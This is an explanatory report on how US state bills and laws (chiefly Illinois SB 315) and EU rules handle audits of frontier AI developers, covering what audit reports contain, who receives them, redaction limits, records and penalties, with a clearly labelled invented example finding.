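# Reporting, record-keeping and penalties in laws that require audits of frontier AI developers

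## Which laws require audits of frontier AI developers

Some laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to hire an independent auditor, who checks whether they follow their own safety rules and presents the findings in a signed audit report. These models are called frontier models, which the US state laws compared here define as general-purpose AI models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Illinois is the only US state that has enacted such an audit requirement. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires audits starting in 2028.

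Legislators who require audits of frontier AI developers must settle six things. They must decide what the auditor may see and what counts as obstruction (withholding access, records or cooperation, or pressing the auditor to change the findings). They must decide what the report contains, who in government receives it, and whether the recipient gets it complete ("unredacted") or with passages removed ("redacted"). They must also decide what the developer publishes, which may be only a short account of the findings, called the public summary. Under a retention duty, they specify which records must be kept, by whom and for how long. These may include the auditor's working papers, which are the notes, copies and analyses behind the findings. Finally, they must choose the sanction. In the US states, it is usually a civil penalty (a fine without a criminal conviction) or an injunction (a court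 order to do something or to stop doing it), which the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, seeks in court.

Lawmakers in California and New York wrote audit clauses before Illinois did, but none of those clauses became law. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have required a yearly audit. It passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act, contained an audit clause when it was introduced. A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 also had one, which is reproduced in a hearing document, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

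| Instrument | Status | Whom it covers | Duty to undergo an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Passed 28–29 August 2024; vetoed September 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, and of some costly fine-tuned versions | Yearly from 1 January 2026; never took effect |
| New York RAISE Act, first print | Introduced 27 March 2025 | Developers with over $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models | Yearly, from the Act's effective date; gone by the print of 9 June 2025 |
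| California SB 53, July 2025 amendments | Before an Assembly committee on 16 July 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly revenue | Yearly from 1 January 2030; gone before signature |
| California SB 53, final | Signed 29 September 2025 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | None |
| New York RAISE Act, final | Signed 19 December 2025; new text in 2026 | As in California's final SB 53 | None |
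| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Frontier developers; audits only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Yearly from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
| New York S10373 | Introduced 15 May 2026; in committee in November 2026 | Large frontier developers under the RAISE Act | Yearly |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Introduced 2025; a bill only | Large developers of foundation models | Yearly |
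| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Verification bodies that the state designates | None |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | AI auditors, through a state registry | None |
| EU AI Act | Adopted 2024 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those posing systemic risk | None; the European Commission examines models itself |

### The clauses that fell away

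SB 1047 would have produced the most demanding audit of the group because it covered every duty in the bill's central section, including many that concerned the model itself. The bill would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down, take reasonable care against mass-casualty harms, and hold back any model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing them. An auditor checking compliance would have had to judge whether the model was safe enough to release, which is much harder than comparing a company's practice with its paperwork. A state agency was to issue binding rules for the audits by 1 January 2027, a year after the first audits fell due. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that safety protocols and enforceable consequences were necessary, but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

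The March 2025 print of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly independent audit, in wording close to SB 1047's. The State Senate had dropped the clause by the B print, dated 9 June, and the legislature passed that version on 12 June, according to the bill history on Open States, a legislative tracker. Five weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mistakenly told its members that the RAISE Act required third-party audits, and called this arguably the most significant difference from SB 53. The committee's footnote links to the earlier A amendment, which probably explains the mistake. The committee also cited New York's example as one reason for writing its own audit clause.

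A better reason for the committee was that a working group Newsom convened after the veto had recommended third-party assessment, because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of what they build. The committee also compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. People who had commented on the working group's draft objected that there were few qualified AI auditors and no settled standards for them to work from. The committee answered that a legal duty would help create the market, and it put the start date off to 2030 to leave time for that. Illinois legislators allowed roughly a year and a half between signature and the first audit duty. It is still unclear whether enough competent firms will exist by 2028.

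SB 53 became law without the audit clause, as the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A large frontier developer must instead describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk and report, with each new model, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Under the Act's wording, a company that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that it used none.

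New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws. Lawmakers then replaced its whole text with one modelled on SB 53. The new text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, did not restore the audit requirement. The Act's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, tried to bring it back in May 2026 with a separate bill, S10373. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, a bill-tracking page, carries the bill's text and his memo, in which he complains that under the RAISE Act "no mechanism exists to verify" that companies follow their safety plans.

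S10373 is worth knowing because its drafters took up problems that the Illinois Act leaves alone. The outside verifier would report on four matters:

- whether the developer followed its framework;
- where the framework is too unclear for anyone to judge;
- whether the developer's redactions were lawful;
- whether its statements to the public and to government conflict with the verifier's findings.

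From 2029, the bill would allow only state-accredited verifiers to do the audits. It was still in a Senate committee in mid-November 2026. Michigan's HB 4668 has not become law either. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (late October 2026) lists only California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI statutes.

### Laws that work without a mandated audit

Two California statutes of September 2026 concern AI auditors but do not require developers to hire them. SB 813 provides for verification bodies that the state designates, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. Both address the shortage of credible auditors that worried commenters in 2025.

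The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of those with "systemic risk", a status it presumes once training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not require them to commission a yearly private audit of their compliance, but Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from them. Under Article 92, the Commission may also evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, if the documents are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

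The expert in the European scheme therefore works for the regulator, which makes the expert more independent than the Illinois auditor, who is hired and paid by the company being audited. But Illinois requires an audit every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. A European examination happens only if the Commission decides to open one, and it may never do so if it has no suspicions.

### What the Illinois audit covers

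The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have some disclosure duties under the Act but do not need an audit.

The auditor tests compliance with Section 10. The core of that section is the frontier AI framework, the developer's written protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without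 meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The developer must publish the framework and comply with it. The document has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, among them the capability thresholds that signal danger, the mitigations that follow, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model), and the risks of using models inside the company. Section 10 also contains:

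- the transparency report that accompanies each new or substantially modified model;
- the summaries of internal-use risk that go to the state's emergency management agency, by default every three months;
- the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework;
- the limits on what a developer may redact from published documents.

The audit covers all of this. The ban on false statements could be awkward to audit, because it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and an auditor would have to judge both conditions.

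The audit does not have to cover Sections 15, 18 or 20 of the Act. Section 15 gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, Section 18 requires a yearly disclosure statement about ownership and contacts, and Section 20 protects whistleblowers. The audit partly overlaps with Section 15 because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. An auditor can check whether staff followed that procedure, but has no duty to check whether the company reported the incident to the state on time.

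This gap looks more like a drafting accident than a decision. Illinois took the opening of its audit clause almost word for word from the first print of the RAISE Act. There, "the requirements of this section" included incident reporting, because the New York State Senate had put audits and incident reporting in the same section. SB 1047 had the same layout. But the rest of the Illinois Act follows California's final SB 53, which puts incident reporting in a separate section, so the copied clause no longer covers it. Section 17 of the Illinois Act also suggests an accident. It allows developers to comply through an equivalent federal law, if the state designates one, but that law must require audits of "critical safety incident reporting" as well as of risk assessment. Read literally, the Act requires a federal substitute to include audits of incident reporting that Illinois itself does not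 require.

A more serious limit is that the developer writes the standard it is audited against. Section 10 prescribes the subjects a framework must cover but almost nothing about how strict it must be, so a company with modest commitments can pass an audit that a more ambitious competitor fails. Vague commitments also make an audit easier to pass, because an auditor cannot easily find a departure from them. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 addressed this problem by requiring the auditor to list every instance where the protocol was too unclear to test, and S10373 has a similar provision. The Illinois Act does not, although a framework that omitted one of the ten subjects entirely would itself breach Section 10.

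In Illinois, the duty to publish and follow a framework and the duty to retain an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that week would find almost no record of compliance with the framework duty. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not define the period under review.

### What the report must contain

Under Section 10(d) the Illinois audit report must include seven things:

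- **(A)** a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- **(B)** any material deviations, meaning departures from the legal requirements serious enough that the auditor must describe them, with an explanation of each deviation, its rationale, and any recommendations for improvement;
- **(C)** a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior people to be responsible and given them real authority;
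- **(D)** a list of the personnel who took part in the audit;
- **(E)** the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those personnel;
- **(F)** the audit's methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
- **(G)** the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

SB 1047 and the first RAISE print had only four items, roughly A, B, C and G. The items Illinois added help an outsider judge the audit itself by showing who did it, what they looked at and whom else they might be working for. But Illinois is less strict about reporting findings. SB 1047 would have required a detailed assessment of the steps taken to comply and "any identified instances of noncompliance", while Illinois lets the auditor leave out any breach it considers immaterial.

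Much therefore depends on the auditor's judgment, because the Act defines neither "substantially complied" nor "material deviations". It calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, where professional bodies have spent decades writing such standards. Auditors of AI safety have no comparable rules. SB 1047 would have had a state agency write them, and S10373 would have the state accredit the verifiers. Illinois relies on conditions for the developer's choice of auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose interpretation of "material" it found too strict.

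## How audit findings reach the state

The Illinois auditor delivers the signed report to the developer, which decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, before the state sees it. Under Section 10(d)(4) of the Illinois General Assembly's Act, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving the report. By the same deadline, it must send the redacted copy to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security ("the agency" below).

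Both offices therefore receive a document that anyone can download. The Act doesn't entitle them to see it before the public does, and their copy has the same gaps. The 30-day deadline runs from the day the developer receives "the audit report", and the Act has no rule about drafts. If a developer spends two months arguing with the auditor over a draft, the 30 days have arguably not started.

Paragraph (4)(B) obliges the developer to give the agency and the attorney general access to the report on request. But this access is also "with redactions", so a request may give the state nothing it doesn't already have.

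The Illinois clause is easier to understand next to SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which had the same two steps. The developer would have published a redacted report and sent it to the attorney general, who would then have known the audit report existed and could have asked for the unredacted version. SB 1047 set no deadline for sending the redacted copy, so Illinois is stricter on timing. But Illinois is much weaker on substance, because its second step does not lead to the complete report.

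The Illinois attorney general can still argue that the copy supplied on request should have fewer redactions than the published one. Courts usually try to give every clause some effect. Subsection (g), which (4)(B) refers to, allows only redactions that are "necessary" to protect certain interests, and its drafters wrote it for documents that a developer publishes. A redaction that is necessary when anyone can read the document may be unnecessary when the only reader is a state office that can keep it confidential. But legislators mentioned redactions twice in a single sentence, which would be odd if they meant to promise a fuller text. A court is unlikely to settle the point before the first audits in 2028.

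Summaries of the Act for business readers give two other versions of the rule, and both are wrong. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says that the developer must provide a copy to the agency and the attorney general "upon request". This leaves out the copy that the developer must send without being asked. An article in the National Law Review says that the developer publishes redacted summaries and shares "full reports" with both offices. Under the enacted text, Public Act 104-0538, the developer must publish the redacted report as well as a summary, and it does not have to send the full report to anyone unasked. The second mistake is more serious because it would lead readers to think that Illinois officials can check what a developer has redacted.

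### Other ways to the complete report

Section 15(f) of the Act exempts from public records requests "any unredacted version" of the audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general. It also exempts any of the auditor's working papers that the state obtains. Legislators probably included these exemptions because they thought the state might hold such documents.

The exemption may be a leftover from a draft that gave the state the complete report. The same list has another sign of careless editing. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20, and Section 30 only concerns the Act's relationship to other laws. The exemption could still be useful, though, because an unredacted report can reach the state in several ways:

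- The developer might hand it over voluntarily, for example to settle a dispute about redactions.
- An employee might disclose it. Section 20 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act.
- The attorney general might obtain it through a lawsuit or an investigation.

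Section 20 covers the developer's employees but not the staff of an outside audit firm. Section 10(d)(1) also lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor, with no exception for disclosures to the state. An auditor who reported an alarming finding to the attorney general could therefore be in breach of contract, and nothing in the Act would clearly protect them.

Investigative subpoenas, which let an official demand documents or testimony before suing anyone, could fill part of the gap. The Act doesn't grant this power to either office, but Section 30 leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so the attorney general keeps any powers that other Illinois laws confer. The most promising of these laws is probably the Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act, which allows the attorney general to subpoena records when a business appears to be engaging in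 unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer told customers that it followed its safety framework and the redacted report suggested otherwise, that might be enough to justify a subpoena. But SB 315 does not make a breach of its own rules a deceptive practice, so a developer that missed a step in its framework and made no claims about it to consumers could argue that the consumer fraud law doesn't apply.

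The attorney general could also sue first and demand the unredacted report in discovery, when each side in a civil case must hand over relevant documents. The Act penalises a developer that fails to transmit a "compliant document", and a report with unlawful redactions is arguably not compliant. The developer must keep the unredacted report, so it would be available for a judge to read privately and decide whether the developer was entitled to hide the redacted passages. But the attorney general would have to sue on suspicion, because someone who has seen only the redacted version and the developer's explanation of the redactions can't tell whether that explanation is honest.

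Subpoenas and lawsuits are a poor substitute for giving the state a right to the audit report. They work best when the state already has outside evidence of a problem, but an audit is supposed to find problems that nobody outside the company knows about.

### California's law on companion chatbots

The obvious way to avoid these problems is to have the auditor file the report directly with the attorney general. California's SB 1119, which covers chatbots designed for sustained social interaction with users, is the closest recent test of how far legislators will go toward requiring this. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). Its short title is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

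The 25 June version of SB 1119 still required every audit report to go to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The attorney general could have shared reports with other prosecutors and, under confidentiality agreements, with researchers. The legislature removed these provisions late in the session, before Newsom signed the bill into law.

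The final text, which the legislative tracker GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available, to send the attorney general a summary of the audit findings within 30 business days of receiving the audit. (GovBuddy's own summary of the bill is also unreliable, because it describes an older version.) The operator's summary must include any material deviations, and a responsible officer must attest that it is accurate, though "not under penalty of perjury". The attorney general can get the report itself only "for cause", which the law doesn't define. The operator then has another 30 business days to provide it. It may make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets and individual privacy, but must tell the attorney general what it has withheld and on what basis. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies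 depends on whether AB 1405, the auditor registry law, takes effect by January 2027, but the process for reporting to the attorney general is the same in both.

Requiring cause to request the report is circular, because the report is the most likely place to find that cause. The summary reduces this problem, since an operator that honestly describes a material deviation will probably give the attorney general cause to ask for more, though one that plays down the deviation may not.

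Legislators may have narrowed the filing rule to save the state money or to answer objections from business. In May, the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119* (2026) warned that a yearly public report on the audits would impose "major costs" on the attorney general, and the bill later dropped that requirement. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had also objected that the compliance obligations were burdensome. The state's costs are a real constraint, because an office that receives complete reports needs people who can understand them.

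### Europe's rule for large online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the audited company still sends the findings to regulators itself but has far less control over their contents. Very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditor's opinion is anything other than "positive", the company has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an "audit implementation report" setting out how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify the decision and describe any alternative measures it has taken. The company must send the audit report and any implementation report to the European Commission and the national regulator where it is established, without undue delay once they are complete, and publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove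 confidential information from the published versions, but must then send the regulators the complete versions and its reasons for each removal. In Illinois, the auditor must make recommendations where they apply, but the developer doesn't have to respond to them, and the state has no complete version to compare with the public one.

### When an auditor must go over the client's head

Some arrangements send the findings only as far as the company's board. The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 asks for external audits and for a board committee to oversee the resulting reports, as described in CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026). American securities law also starts with the board, but it has a rule for what happens if the board does nothing. Section 10A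 of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies to the accounting firms that audit public companies. It works as follows:

1. During the audit, the firm becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act has or may have occurred. An illegal act is a violation of any law or binding regulation, whether or not it seems to affect the accounts.
2. The firm determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. If so, it considers the possible effect on the financial statements, including fines and damages.
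3. As soon as practicable, the firm informs the appropriate level of management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows. It may skip this only if the matter is clearly inconsequential.
4. The firm reports its conclusions directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the financial statements, if the company has not taken timely and appropriate remedial action, and if it expects this failure to justify either a departure from its standard audit opinion or its resignation.
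5. The company has one business day after the board receives that report to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and must give the firm a copy of the notice.
6. If the firm doesn't receive the copy in time, it has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. Resigning doesn't release it from this duty.

Congress also protected the firm from private lawsuits over what it writes in such a report to the SEC, but an Illinois auditor has no comparable protection.

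Most problems should never get past step 3, because a company that fixes the problem avoids the remaining steps. This answers a common worry about direct reporting, that the auditor will report every lapse to the state. Step 4 is the weak point, because the audit firm has to conclude that a paying client has failed to deal with its own lawbreaking, and a firm that wants to keep the client has reasons to find the remedy adequate.

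Lawmakers adapting Section 10A for a frontier AI statute would need to replace the financial test in step 4 with one based on catastrophic risk, because a developer can run a serious risk of mass casualties without any effect on its accounts. The existing Section 10A will apply to AI developers that list their shares (Anthropic registered for an initial public offering in November 2026, according to CBS News). A breach of the Illinois Act would count as an illegal act for their accountants, but it would rarely reach the SEC this way because the Illinois penalties are too small to be material to companies of this size.

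### One finding, followed through each route

Suppose a developer's framework forbids it to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until an outside team has tested the safeguards. During the 2028 audit, the auditor discovers that the developer put such a model on sale before the tests were finished. The auditor tells managers the same day (day 0) and on day 60 delivers the signed report, which describes the early release as a material deviation. The developer neither withdraws the model nor completes the tests.

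The chatbot, platform and securities laws don't cover this case, so the table below uses only their procedures. It ignores public holidays. For Section 10A, it assumes that the auditor gives managers 30 days to act, that the AI version of the materiality test is met, and that days 30 to 32 are business days.

| Route | Before the report is finished | After day 60 | When the state can read the complete finding |
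|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | Redacted report to the agency, the attorney general and the public by day 90 | No guaranteed date |
| California SB 1047 | An incident report by day 3, if the lapse qualifies | Redacted report to the attorney general and the public, with no deadline | On request, once the report exists |
| California SB 1119 | Nothing | Attested summary by day 102; public summary by day 150 | By day 144 if the attorney general has cause and asks on day 102, minus permitted redactions |
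| Auditor files directly (no law here requires it) | Nothing | Complete report on day 60 | Day 60 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Nothing | Complete report soon after day 60; company's written response around day 90 | Soon after day 60 |
| US Section 10A | Auditor reports to the board on day 30; company notifies the regulator by day 31 | Regulator already knows | Day 32, from the auditor, if the company stayed silent |

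SB 1047 would have given the state early warning because it defined a safety incident broadly. The definition included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and releasing a dangerous model with untested safeguards could well qualify. The developer would have had 72 hours to report after learning the facts. Illinois also has a 72-hour rule, but most of its incident categories require that someone has already been hurt, and the remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer. A release like this that has not yet hurt anyone fits none of these categories.

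So in Illinois the state receives nothing for three months, and what it then learns depends on what the developer redacts. The developer could not lawfully hide the deviation just because it is embarrassing, but it could make a fair case for removing the test results, the description of the weak safeguards and perhaps the details of what the model can do, since all of these might help an attacker. The attorney general might then read that the developer deviated from its release procedure, with the description of the model's relevant capabilities blacked out. It would be hard to tell from that whether the developer had filed a form late or put the public in serious danger.

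The developer could also respond by changing the framework so that it no longer requires the tests before release. Illinois would require it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If the developer made the change on day 1, the published change could be the first public sign of trouble, about two months before the redacted report. The change would make the model's continued sale easier to defend, but it would not cure the earlier breach.

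Day 0 may come late because the Illinois audit is yearly and has no deadline for completion. A model could be on sale for a year or more before an auditor looks at how the company released it. Sending the auditor's findings to the state faster would shorten only the last part of that delay.

### Should the developer control the report?

The best argument for the Illinois approach is secrecy. A thorough audit report could describe how to get past a model's safeguards or reveal weaknesses in the security around its weights, and every extra copy is another that could be stolen. A state emergency agency is not an obvious place to keep such material. The Act reflects this concern elsewhere by letting developers require auditors to work on company premises and restrict their note-taking. Emailing the auditors' conclusions to two government offices would be inconsistent with those precautions.

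Another argument against sending every complete report to the attorney general is that engineers may speak less freely to an auditor if their words go straight to the only official who can sue the company for penalties under the Act. Companies might also coach their staff, and auditors might write vaguely to avoid starting a lawsuit, which would make the reports less useful to the state.

The secrecy argument justifies limits on copying the report, but not withholding it from officials entirely. The developer could let a few cleared officials read it on company premises, under the same conditions as the auditor. Even SB 1047 would have given the attorney general only "access" to the unredacted text, which needn't mean a file on a state server. Illinois law already provides for the agency to receive summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and Section 15 requires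 both offices to restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The same precautions seem adequate for an audit report.

The argument from candour has a different weakness. The Act requires the auditor to describe material deviations and doesn't let a developer redact them merely because they expose it to a penalty. If developers follow the law, the attorney general will learn about the deviations anyway, so redactions protect candour only to the extent that developers misuse them. Candour may justify shielding interview notes or the names of individual engineers, but it is a poor reason to withhold the auditor's conclusions.

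A better compromise would combine parts of the existing routes. The developer could keep sending out the redacted report, while state officials gained a right to read the complete one on site. The auditor would contact the state directly only about a serious deviation that the board had failed to correct, as under Section 10A. This would create few new copies of sensitive material and leave most lapses for the company to fix. The agency would still need staff who can understand the reports, but the Act already lets it charge large developers for the cost of administering the law.

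## What the public gets to read

Illinois officials receive the same redacted report as everyone else, so the publication rules largely determine what anyone outside the company learns from an audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post on its website its own "high-level summary of the audit findings" and a copy of the report that it has edited "with appropriate redactions".

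The Act has almost no rules about the summary. It doesn't define "high-level", doesn't require the developer to mention material deviations, and doesn't require the auditor to approve the text. The main protection is Section 10's ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, which applies to the summary as it would to a press release. The ban should deter lies, but it will be harder to use against a summary that is just uninformative.

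The Illinois Act requires the risk summaries in developers' transparency reports to be machine-readable. It has no such rule for the audit documents, so developers could publish those as scanned images. The Act also sets no minimum time for keeping the audit documents online.

The first published reports may also show fewer problems than the companies had a year earlier. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), suggests that developers consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory, so that they can find and fix problems. The advice is sensible, but the public would probably never see the results, because the duty to publish covers only the audits that the Act requires.

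### What the developer may redact

Section 10(g) lists the permitted grounds for redaction. The California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had a shorter list and a slightly looser test.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for each redaction | "Necessary" | "Reasonably necessary" |
| Trade secrets | Yes, with no definition in the Act | Yes, as defined in the state's Civil Code |
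| Public safety | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's cybersecurity | Yes | Not listed |
| US national security | Yes | Not listed |
| Other law | Redactions needed to comply with federal or state law | Information that is confidential under state and federal law |
| Explanation of redactions | Required | Not required |
| Separate public summary | Required | Not required |

On paper, Illinois's "necessary" test is stricter than the one in SB 1047. A developer that removed a passage out of reasonable but mistaken caution would probably have been safe under SB 1047. Illinois has a good-faith exception for false statements but not for redactions. The difference may be small in practice, because American courts often read "necessary" to mean something less than indispensable. Illinois's extra grounds for redaction may not matter much either, since a Californian developer could have argued that a weakness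 in its security was a matter of public safety.

In Illinois, subsection (g) applies whenever a developer publishes documents to comply with Section 10, which includes the audit clause. This leaves only a weak basis for an argument developers might make, that "appropriate redactions" is a separate and more generous standard for audit reports.

The Illinois Act lets a developer restrict an auditor's note-taking and copying to protect "trade secrets and confidential business information", but its redaction clause covers only the trade secrets from that pair. A developer may therefore stop an auditor from copying the minutes of an awkward meeting, but if the auditor describes the meeting in the report, the developer needs a reason other than confidentiality to remove the description. Findings about management, such as who was responsible for a safeguard and whether they had any authority, should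 mostly survive redaction.

The report must name the people who carried out the audit. Privacy isn't a listed reason for redaction either, so the developer has to leave those names in unless another law or a real safety concern applies. The names help readers check the auditors for conflicts of interest.

The developer must also describe "the character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Some exception of this kind is unavoidable, because describing a redacted passage can reveal the weakness that the redaction is meant to hide. But the exception also gives a developer an excuse to label every redaction "cybersecurity" without further explanation.

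### Who can object

Only the attorney general can sue a developer over excessive redactions. Section 25 gives that office the exclusive right to sue for penalties and states that the Act creates no private right of action. Capitol News Illinois reported that legislators added the bar on private suits by amendment. A customer, journalist or rival company that thinks a developer has redacted too much can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under the Act.

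The penalty applies to a developer that fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document", a term the Act doesn't define. The term is better read as requiring every redaction to meet the standard in subsection (g) than as limiting how much a developer can redact, since most of a report about a serious security failure might be lawfully redacted. One unlawful redaction would then make the report non-compliant. Because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, the court would consider how important that redaction was when setting it.

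Outsiders can spot two kinds of breach without seeing the complete report. The first is a developer publishing nothing, which would be fairly easy to notice because the state agency must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. New York City requires employers to post audits of hiring software but has no such list, so a missing audit there proves little. The second is a developer redacting text without explanation, in which case it would have to show why even a short description would be dangerous.

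The auditor wrote the original report, so it is best placed to recognise an unlawful redaction. But the Act gives the auditor no say before publication, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from complaining publicly afterwards. The next year's auditor could still identify the redaction, because the audit covers the limits on redaction and the auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. For example, an auditor working in 2029 could compare the published and unredacted versions of the 2028 report and record an unlawful redaction as a material deviation, although the developer would also control redactions to the 2029 report, under the same limits.

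### An invented finding in three versions

The finding, company and auditor below are invented. The finding concerns model weights, which a thief could use to run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Full report (invented) | The framework requires two people to approve every copy of unreleased model weights that leaves the secure cluster. The audit team sampled 40 transfers from March to June 2028. Nine had only one approval. All nine went through an emergency account that 14 engineers share and that skips the second check. The account was still open when the audit ended. The head of security learned of the problem in April and postponed the repair until after a product launch. This is a material deviation. The company should close the account immediately. |
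| Redacted report (invented) | The framework requires two people to approve every copy of unreleased model weights that leaves the secure cluster. The audit team sampled 40 transfers from March to June 2028. Nine had only one approval. ██████████ The head of security learned of the problem in April and postponed the repair until after a product launch. This is a material deviation. ██████████ *Developer's note: removed details of an access-control weakness that remains under repair. Ground: cybersecurity.* |
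| Public summary (invented) | The auditor concluded that the company substantially complied with Section 10. The auditor identified one deviation, relating to approval records for internal transfers, and the company has accepted the recommendation. |

The redacted version seems lawful. It hides the route a thief could use, but a reader still learns that the control failed in nearly a quarter of the sampled transfers and that a senior manager knew. A cautious developer might want to remove the count too, because it reveals that someone can get around the second approval. That would be a closer case, though the count alone doesn't reveal how to do it.

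The summary is much worse, because "approval records" suggests missing paperwork and "internal transfers" doesn't mention the weights. The attorney general might have a case that the summary is misleading, but the developer would reply that every word is accurate. Readers can see the problem only because the redacted report is on the same website. If the developer had also blacked out the sentence about the head of security, citing cybersecurity, the public would have little reason to doubt the summary.

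If the company closes the account a week after publication, the cybersecurity reason for the redaction is largely gone, but the Act never requires the developer to publish the missing passages. The developer must keep the complete report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years after that, but the public never gains a right to see it.

### Public records requests and the state's yearly report

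The public can't use the Illinois Freedom of Information Act to get the complete report from the state, even where an office has a copy, because Section 15(f) exempts it. The section also exempts the auditor's working papers, reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of risk from internal use, and reports from employees.

These exemptions apply to whole documents, whether or not every page is sensitive. The public loses little when the audit report is withheld, since a redacted version is already online. But the working papers have no public version. They might contain harmless material that would help outsiders judge the audit, such as how many staff the auditors interviewed or how they chose their samples, and the state could refuse to release any of it. Still, the exemptions don't prohibit the attorney general from quoting the documents in a lawsuit, so some of their contents could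 become public.

SB 1047 had narrower exemptions. It would have exempted only the copies of the audit report and the developer's safety protocol that the attorney general received under the bill. It didn't expressly exempt working papers, incident reports or developers' yearly compliance statements, although California's general exemptions might have covered some of these. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such limits on public access. They wrote that the documents might contain proprietary information, or information about models that could threaten public safety.

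From January 2029, the Illinois agency must send a yearly report to the General Assembly and the governor. The report must contain anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents, any recommended changes to the Act, and whatever else the agency considers relevant to frontier model safety. The agency could use that last category to report, for example, that several auditors had found the same weakness. But it doesn't have to mention the audits, and the Act doesn't expressly require it to publish the report. If the state publishes no comparison, readers will have to make their own from documents that each developer has redacted in its own way.

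### Confidentiality in California's auditor law

AB 1405, California's auditor registry law, once had an explicit confidentiality rule. The March 2026 text in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* would have let an auditor disclose a client's confidential information only with written permission or in listed situations. These included obeying a subpoena, answering a regulator's official inquiry, defending itself against the client in court, and undergoing review by other professionals.

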